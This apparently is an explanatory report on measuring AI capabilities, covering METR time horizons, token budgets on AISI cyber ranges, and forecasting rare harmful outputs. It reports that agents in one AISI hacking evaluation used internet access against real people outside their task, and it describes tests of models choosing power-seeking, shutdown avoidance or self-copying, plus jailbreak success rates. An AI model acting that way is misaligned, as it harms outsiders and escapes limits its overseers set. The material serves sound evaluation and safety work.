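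The comparison is loose because METR's measurements were becoming less precise. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model succeeded at so much of the suite that the result depended heavily on the few remaining long tasks. METR had tried to fix this in January with a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate (METR, 2026). But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

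Choices in the analysis also began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The correction lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

An outside analysis suggests that METR's doubling time is safer to use than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but taking account of people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would raise or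 lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questioned METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. For longer tasks, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumed. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours. A growth rate that includes the easier period may not reliably predict later growth, even if the doubling time is statistically robust.

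By November, Kinniment and colleagues had added harder tasks and tasks that require judgement, and public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the harder tasks with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long horizon on programming tasks is a poor guide to performance on this kind of work. A person also has to grade each result, so measuring how performance changes with compute takes a lot of human time.

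### Whether benchmarks overstate real ability

METR also thought its estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was high enough because, in its experience, agents rarely did as well in real settings as on benchmarks. It therefore treated benchmark results as rough upper bounds on what agents could do in the world. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming problems made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In early 2025, METR had found that AI gave experienced open-source developers little or no productivity benefit, although models already had time horizons of about an hour.

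The differences between METR's tasks and most jobs are a good explanation for such a gap. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that decides whether the agent has succeeded. Most jobs depend on earlier conversations and other people, and have no such program. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when it judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

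Data from AI companies suggest that the gap was still large in late 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compared METR-style horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons by converting the models' scores on a general index of capabilities, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but only an enormous conversion error would remove a 33-fold gap.

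METR's prediction that models developed by May 2026 were unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold also seems to have held. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's later study of Anthropic found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The prediction was about researchers' speed, while the study measured progress in capabilities, and the two can differ because researchers could work much faster while still waiting for experiments to finish. The evidence is also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026).

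A twofold acceleration is far below tenfold, but well above the negligible benefit that METR had measured in early 2025. The gap between benchmarks and real work did not stop AI from becoming useful for the kind of work METR was worried about. It may have delayed the effect by some months rather than limiting how large it could become.

The argument is weakest for misuse, which METR did not assess in its study of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An attacker can pick a task that suits the agent, supply the missing context, and step in when it gets stuck, so the agent doesn't need to be able to do a whole office job. Breaking into a computer system can also closely resemble a benchmark task, with a clear goal and quick feedback. The gap between benchmark and real-world performance may therefore be large on average for ordinary work but small for the most dangerous tasks. A tester who lowers a hacking score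 by the average gap could badly underestimate the risk.

### The UK protocol for elicitation experiments

In its checks, METR still relied on its own judgement about which scaffolds to try and which failures to fix. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tried to make such choices more consistent by outlining a checklist for its researchers. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that existing methods were inconsistent and often did not carry over from one model or task to another. The institute cited research in which elicitation improved performance by about the same amount as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

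An experiment under the protocol goes roughly as follows:

1. The researchers establish a baseline, so that they can tell how much a new prompt or scaffold adds.
2. They decide what type of analysis they will do, and run a small pilot study.
3. They check that material from the test tasks has not leaked into the tasks they use for development, and allow for differences between the two sets.
4. They find and fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help, including step-by-step reasoning.
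5. They report the result in a standard format, even if the technique did not work, so that colleagues do not repeat the experiment.

The third step guards against overstating a model's capability, the opposite of the error that worried METR. If researchers keep adjusting a scaffold until it passes a particular set of tasks, the score may rise without the model improving at anything else. Recording failed techniques also makes a plateau more believable. A finding that no scaffold helped is more convincing if readers can see that the testers tried twenty scaffolds rather than two, the number METR tried with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

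The checklist covers methods that use extra inference compute, such as generating several answers and choosing the best, or having several copies of a model criticise each other. UK AISI also uses elicitation experiments to represent different attackers, with varying technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing. The results can show, for example, whether a novice with a small budget could use a model to cause harm, and separately whether an expert with a large budget could.

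The institute acknowledged that part of elicitation is a craft, and treated its advice on the more creative parts as norms that would change with experience. It also wanted other testers to adopt shared practices. A year later, an international network of government AI institutes published guidance for outside evaluators that included elicitation experiments among the steps of running an evaluation (NAAIMES, 2026).

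## Success rates that keep rising with the token budget, November 2025 to 2026

METR had found that about 5 million tokens per attempt captured most of what GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could do on its tasks, which mostly involve software. In March 2026, however, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, reported that recent models kept solving more hacking tasks as the token budget grew, even well beyond the limits most testers used.

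AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that older models soon lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Extra tokens therefore mostly added cost, which gave testers a reason to keep budgets small. AISI and Irregular found that this changed with the models released in November 2025, the same month as METR's study.

### The study by AISI and Irregular

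Each organisation ran part of its private collection of hacking tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular instead capped the number of turns, or rounds in which the model acts and sees the result, at 1,000.

A run this long does not fit into a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. AISI therefore used compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the history with a summary. A later AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), also used compaction. Its agents summarised their earlier work whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among the models. Each summary loses some detail, and a poor one might leave out a password the agent had found or an approach that had already failed.

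Fifty million tokens is also less work than it sounds, because McFadyen and colleagues counted everything a model reads as well as what it writes, and an agent rereads its history at every step. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software problems, they equated 250 turns with about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn. At that rate, 50 million tokens would last roughly 780 turns, not far from Irregular's limit.

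In both sets of tests, the older models' success rates levelled off sooner, while the newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

AISI ran the old and new models in the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the difference in their results came from the models themselves. But it could not say precisely how much the scaffold contributed. It also made too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely, and warned that the curves and plateaus could shift with more data.

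An attempt at AISI's limit cost about $10 on average and never reached $60. Irregular's attempts cost under $1 on easier challenges, up to $20 on most others and close to $100 on a few hard ones. Anthropic had budgeted roughly $1,000 per attempt in 2023, so a single long run was well within what testers had been willing to pay. The expense comes from repeating runs across many models and tasks. McFadyen and colleagues drew on five attempts by each of ten models at each of 71 AISI hacking tasks. At $10 an attempt, those 3,550 runs would cost about $35,500.

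### What a higher success rate costs

AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller one, or about 4.64 doublings, so

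gain per doubling = (30 − 5) / log₂(50 / 2) ≈ 5.4 percentage points

The model would need another 25-fold increase in tokens, to 1.25 billion, to gain another 25 points. If costs rose in proportion, a $10 attempt would cost $250.

In this example, a tester who stopped at 2 million tokens would miss five-sixths of the successes that appear by 50 million. But a user with ten times the 50-million-token budget would gain only about 18 points. Testing with a large budget therefore leaves less room for unexpected gains after release, as long as the rule still holds at budgets nobody has tried.

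The smooth rise is an average over many tasks. A single task may be impossible below a certain token budget and fairly easy above it, and a tester worried about one kind of attack can't find that threshold on the average curve.

Irregular proposed another measure, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is high with a very small budget because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as a larger budget brings more successes, but eventually rises again because the extra tokens go to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or faces a problem it cannot solve. On difficult challenges, both organisations' curves fell and then rose. AISI suggests that testers look for the lowest point, to learn as much as possible about capability without overspending.

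That works for estimating what an attack would cost, but it is a risky way to choose the budget for a safety test. Suppose the hypothetical model follows the log rule exactly, and each run stops as soon as it succeeds. The model then uses the fewest tokens per success, roughly 36 million, when each run is limited to about 3 million tokens, but it succeeds only 8% of the time. With a limit of 50 million tokens, it would use about 130 million tokens per success and succeed 30% of the time. An attacker with thousands of possible targets might prefer the smaller budget. That budget may be useless to someone who needs to break into one well-protected system, and a tester who stopped there would miss most of what the model could do.

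### Attacks on simulated networks

Most of AISI's hacking tasks each test one narrow skill. AISI also has cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must carry out a long series of steps. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on two of these ranges. One, The Last Ones, simulates a company network and has 32 steps. The other simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps.

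Performance again rose with the logarithm of the budget, with no plateau up to 100 million tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed 1.7 of the attack's 32 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. A 59% gain on 9.8 steps would give about 15.6, less than half of the attack. The best single run reached step 22. On the industrial range, even the most recent models averaged fewer than 1.5 steps, and none got past the third step.

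Folkerts and colleagues point out that the operator needed no particular technical skill to get these gains. More attackers can therefore use extra serial compute than can use most other kinds of elicitation.

The gains from larger token budgets have limits. When McFadyen and colleagues examined five models on The Last Ones, three were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had stalled, probably because the later steps were too hard for it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had levelled off after completing most of the steps.

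Measures of partial progress can also hide a sharp change in whether a model completes the whole attack, which is the outcome that matters most. AISI now estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, up from 14 in the original study. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test limited to 10 million tokens would have correctly shown that no model could finish the attack within that limit, but it would have been a poor guide to what an attacker could do.

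### Mathematics, software and health care

McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether the pattern held outside hacking. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, unusually large token budgets on five benchmarks. All the models used the same simple scaffold, with compaction, and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct or how well it scored, while in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

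In this table, the typical budget is the largest one that testers commonly use. The fourth column shows how many points the models gained from exceeding it. The last column shows the gain from splitting the tested budget into ten separate attempts rather than using it for one long run.

| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Tested budget, in tokens | Gain beyond the typical budget | Gain from ten shorter attempts |
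|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (health-care questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 28.3 |

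The small software gains can be reconciled with AISI's July 2026 analysis, which drew on the same research and reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Some testers already allow 7 million tokens or more on these benchmarks, and most of the improvement comes before that point. The 25% figure therefore suggests that tests limited to 1 million tokens understate performance, but it has little bearing on tests that allow 16 million.

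The gain in mathematics is larger, but it is much less certain because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 FrontierMath problems. The two oldest models levelled off at smaller token budgets, while later models generally kept improving up to larger ones.

The scoring may also overstate the benefit of larger budgets. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model never identified which one. Pass@k has the same weakness for a user without an answer key. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

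All six models levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens, but HealthBench also had the largest gain from separate attempts. An answer counted as a success in this comparison if it scored above the overall median. One long run succeeded 50% of the time, and the best of ten shorter runs succeeded 78% of the time. So extra compute can produce better medical answers even where longer runs don't, provided that somebody can recognise the best answer.

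On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less than older ones from splitting the token budget across several attempts. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long run. In 2024, by contrast, METR's agents scored higher on research problems when they restarted every half hour. The newer results suggest that models have become better at building on their own work, so limiting the length of each run now lowers their scores more than it used to.

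The July 2026 study *Beyond Success Rate* found that spending more on each attempt raised success on Cybench, the set of hacking challenges that US AISI used for o1, but brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score on BOTS v1 with fewer tokens than some of its rivals used. This is only one defensive benchmark, but it would be worrying if the pattern proved general, because attackers would then gain more than defenders from cheaper compute.

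### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI's July analysis also looked at why a larger budget keeps bringing in new successes. It took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks, and found the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each one. This number rose with the time a skilled person would need, roughly according to

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^e

with e between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs between about 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. Because AISI used the cheapest successful run for each task, the pattern probably reflects the amount of work involved and not just wasteful agents.

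As a tester steadily raises the token budget, agents can finish longer tasks, so the average success rate rises smoothly. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first.

AISI says that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week of work. The last figure looks high for the successful runs that used the fewest tokens. If The Last Ones takes 20 hours of human work and at least 30 million tokens, the formula gives about 50 to 60 million for a 40-hour week. Agents may need billions for some week-long projects, but that doesn't mean all such work is too expensive to test. Individual tasks varied widely around the trend, and AISI has checked it only for software and hacking.

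Factors other than tokens also limit the agents. In AISI's tests, a 20-fold larger budget let models complete tasks about seven times as long. If tokens were the only limit, the formula implies that the tasks would be at least 20 times as long. Longer tasks are often harder, and a larger budget doesn't help an agent that lacks an idea the task requires.

### How the budget changes the measured speed of progress

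The sevenfold increase comes from AISI's cyber time horizon, the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the 50% METR usually reports. AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when measuring it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do but says it keeps results comparable over the years. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

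AISI tested GPT-5.5 on six tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the model solved five of them on every attempt. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

In the July analysis, AISI recalculated the horizons as if it had allowed different token budgets. The best models' horizon rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million, and another recent model's rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours. AISI had earlier said its longest task was 12 hours, so unless it had since added longer ones, the 14-hour figure was an extrapolation beyond anything it had tested. It is safer to conclude that at 50 million tokens, the suite was nearly too easy to measure the best models' horizon.

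Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the budget affected the apparent speed of progress. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the growth trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Because horizons grow exponentially, in the time it takes the horizon to grow tenfold at the smaller budget, it would grow about 40-fold at the larger one.

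The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 67 to 91 days at the smaller token budget and 40 to 50 days at the larger one. Both are much shorter than AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months, which covered models from late 2024 to February 2026. That estimate was close to the 4.2 months AISI calculated from METR's software tasks, so the agreement between the two organisations depended partly on how many tokens AISI allowed.

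A developer that sets its safety margin by projecting a time horizon forward can therefore get both the starting horizon and its growth rate wrong. At the midpoints of The Decoder's ranges, a 2-hour horizon that doubles every 79 days reaches about 10 hours after six months, while a 14-hour horizon that doubles every 45 days reaches more than 220. The second figure is unreliable because it lies far outside the range of AISI's tasks and its trend comes from only a few models. Still, the comparison shows that the choice of token budget can affect a forecast more than most of the statistical uncertainties that testers report.

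Which trend better measures the speed of AI progress depends on the purpose. The 2.5-million-token trend is better for comparing this year's models with last year's on equal terms. The other is closer to what an attacker willing to spend $10 or $20 on a task would experience. At both budgets, newer models still did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

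### Why METR saw a plateau

AISI and Irregular acknowledged that, given METR's results, the gains at high budgets may not extend to all software tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, almost doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points, so METR's plateau was probably not a mistake or a peculiarity of its tests.

The length of the tasks may explain much of the difference. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person 2 hours 42 minutes. If a 20-hour attack needs 30 million tokens, AISI's formula implies that a task of 2 hours 42 minutes needs between 4 and 7 million, which is close to the 5 million at which METR's gains became modest. The calculation is rough because it starts from a single cyber range, but it suggests that METR's agent had completed the tasks it was able to do before it reached its token limit.

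Much larger token budgets can improve results on software tasks that are long enough. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, tests whether models can rebuild existing programs from scratch. According to AISI, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress on MirrorCode work that would take a human engineer weeks, progress that earlier models could not make.

Feedback probably matters too. An agent looking for a hidden flag can tell it hasn't finished until it finds one, and AISI also told the agents in its tests whether they had succeeded. An agent writing a program may wrongly judge its work complete, submit it and leave most of the budget unused. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs without feedback, only 8% of attempts on SWE-Bench Pro used up the budget, because the agents usually settled on one answer and repeated it. On TerminalBench, where all six models were still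 improving at the limit, 34% of attempts used it up.

However, telling agents whether their answers were right made no significant difference to their success on TerminalBench or FrontierMath. It helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the agents had no tools to check their work. The useful distinction may be whether an agent can get information from the task itself, for example by running its code, rather than whether the tester provides it.

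The scaffolds also differed. AISI relied on compaction for its long runs. METR tried compaction too, and a more refined version might have moved its plateau to a higher budget.

METR judged that a larger budget was unlikely to help GPT-5, but on AISI's hacking tasks GPT-5 and even the older o3 were still improving at 50 million tokens. The age of the models therefore explains less of the disagreement than it seems to. Different definitions of a plateau may explain part of it. McFadyen and colleagues treated a model as still improving if, at the current rate, a tenfold larger budget would raise its score by at least 1 percentage point. METR could reasonably have called such a slow rise a plateau.

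Still, newer models gain more from large budgets, and Tillman (2026) offers a possible reason in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*. He argues that early reasoning models such as o1 could make good use of extra compute only up to the largest amount they had used on a task in training. He thinks developers learned only within the past year to train models that keep improving beyond that amount, and perhaps only in some fields. If he is right, testers can't infer from a model's training a firm limit on how much compute it can use well. Outsiders can't easily check the theory because they don't know how much compute developers spend on each task in training.

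None of these studies ran the same models in the same scaffold on both METR's tasks and AISI's, so the relative importance of these causes is unknown. The causes also don't fully explain why TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro behaved differently. Both consist of software tasks with automatic tests, yet all six models were still improving on one, while results on the other were mixed. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra compute helps where a task leaves room for search and self-correction. That is plausible, but testers could use it to choose a budget only if they could measure this room in advance.

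### Tests of newer models

AISI has since run most of its cyber-range tests with a limit of 100 million tokens. In the spring of 2026, a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete the industrial range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. AISI thought performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

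Large token budgets did not make weaker models equal to stronger ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 100-million-token runs of two Chinese open-weight models. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older. A full run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6. About 70 DeepSeek runs would cost as much as one Opus run, but the extra runs wouldn't help if every run stopped at the same obstacle.

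On its narrow hacking tasks, AISI matched each open model with the older closed models that performed most like it. The matches stayed the same when AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million and used its full set of tasks. A small budget may therefore be enough to estimate how far one group of models trails another, but it is much less suitable for deciding whether a model can carry out a particular attack.

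In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, before its developer published the weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, with the same limit, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so a tester who made only one attempt would probably have concluded that it couldn't.

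Tests on this scale are slow and expensive. By August, some evaluations of the best models needed hundreds of millions of tokens, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026). *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes an AISI tool that saves money by ending repetitions of a task once its success rate is clear. In trials, it removed 57–97% of the planned repetitions without changing the overall conclusions. It stops less readily when the success rate is close to zero, where one rare success could matter a great deal. Each remaining run may still need a very large token budget.

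Safety has become another constraint on testing. In August, AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking evaluations had used their internet access to take action against real people, which was not part of their task. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, after adding real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. AISI had given agents internet access because attackers have it. Agents without it may do worse in a test than in a real attack, however many tokens they get.

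AISI's latest results, published on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), come from a new range with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have failed more than half the time.

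The test was in some ways easier than an attack on a real company. No security team was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the agents more initial access than AISI had intended, although they still had no passwords. However, the agents had no internet access. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every attempt, but AISI said it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

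## Estimating high-budget results from cheaper runs, 2025 to 2026

Even if GPT-5.6 Sol failed AISI's test again with ten times the budget, AISI could not rule out a success with a hundred times the budget. Testers also can't make as many attempts as users will, since a typical test set has hundreds to thousands of queries and the most popular models answer billions a day. Testers therefore need a way to estimate large-budget results from small-budget ones.

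Counting failures does not get them very far. Suppose a tester takes 1,000 samples from a model and none of them shows a certain harmful behaviour. If the behaviour occurs at rate p, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^1000. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a general shortcut for K samples without a success, which is that the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/K. A test of 1,000 samples with no harmful events is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 3,000 per million uses. The true rate could be zero, but showing that it averages no more than one per million would take about three million samples with no harmful events.

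Developers can test a model on a very large sample of ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying recent conversations with a new model and counting how often it misbehaves. The estimates differed from the rates OpenAI measured after release by a median factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were about ten times worse. But OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

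### Forecasting from the highest-risk queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict rare failures from test sets that contained none. They noted that a model may eventually comply with a request it nearly always refuses if someone sends the request often enough. Some refused requests are much more likely to succeed than others, and a tester can measure how likely.

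The method works as follows:

1. The tester collects a sample of queries from the same source as the later ones, such as 1,000 attempts to get instructions for making a poison.
2. For each query, the tester estimates the elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour.
3. The tester converts each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
4. The tester takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, predicts that the top end of many distributions will follow such a line.
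5. To forecast the worst of n queries, the tester sets S(ψ) to 1/n and solves for the score:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Converting back gives the forecast probability, p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

The slope a is negative, so the forecast rises with n. Each tenfold increase in queries shrinks −log p by the same fraction. Suppose the top 1% of queries each work at least once in a million tries, and the top 0.1% at least once in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by one-third, from −6 to −4. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will work about 0.2% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. A tester who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly see only refusals.

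Jones and colleagues tried this with Claude models on requests for instructions involving ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They also used multiple-choice questions to test whether a Claude model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere under up to 100,000 different system prompts. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for up to 90,000, and for one measure they reused queries to simulate up to 500,000. For comparison, they used a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries, so typical queries largely determine the forecast for extreme ones.

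The table gives the average errors from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means an estimate is off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst harmful query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of harmful queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
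| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The extreme-value method was clearly better. Its forecasts for the worst harmful query were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. But its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, even though 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. A developer using these forecasts would usually need only a modest safety margin but occasionally an enormous one, without knowing which it needed.

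Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which a developer can read from the model's internal probabilities without sampling answers. This takes little compute but misses harmful answers that are worded differently. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, though the test covered only substances for which sampling could measure the probabilities.

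The method is better suited to testing safeguards than capabilities. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may already be able to, and its refusals can fail with a small, measurable probability. But an agent that cannot yet break into a network may have no measurable probability of success.

### Cheaper estimates of rare outputs

Two groups have since worked on the expensive step, estimating tiny probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activity, so that harmful answers become common. They sample from this version and then correct for having done so:

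estimated p = average of h(x) · P(x) / Q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and Q(x) is the unsafe version's. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues also showed why one answer per request is a poor test. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Their method needs the model's weights, so an outside tester with ordinary access can't use it. They tested it on small models that answer immediately, not on reasoning models or agents.

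*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviours using only the model's answers. The method divides a rare event into stages of increasing severity and multiplies the probabilities of getting from one stage to the next. If one in ten prompts reaches the first stage, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, four stages give an estimate of one in 10,000 without 10,000 random attempts. The method used as few as 200 evaluations, and the models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the tests covered excessively long or repetitive answers, which have an obvious scale of severity. The prompts were also artificial, so the results are useful for comparing models but do not predict how often users will see the behaviour.

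### Predicting many attempts from a few

A related problem is using a small number of attempts at a task to predict pass@k for a large k, as when a user keeps retrying. In *Large Language Monkeys*, average success rose along a regular curve. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) noted in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this was odd. On a single task, each extra attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt fails by the same factor, so that chance should fall exponentially. But the average over many tasks improved much more slowly, with −log(pass@k) falling as a power of k.

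They explained the difference by the spread of difficulty between tasks. Suppose the chance of success per attempt, p, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of tasks. The average share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1 / (k + 1)

After 99 attempts, 1% of the tasks remain unsolved, although a typical task, with p = 50%, would almost certainly be solved within the first ten. Further progress then depends almost entirely on how many tasks have a very small p.

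Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), then for large k

−log(pass@k) ∝ k^(−b)

Conversely, under mild conditions, a power law implies a distribution of this shape. The pattern held on mathematics problems and on attempts to jailbreak leading models, meaning to get past their safeguards. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Attackers jailbroke it on every request within the sampling budget, so there was no group of very resistant requests to slow the rise in average attack success, which was faster than a power law.

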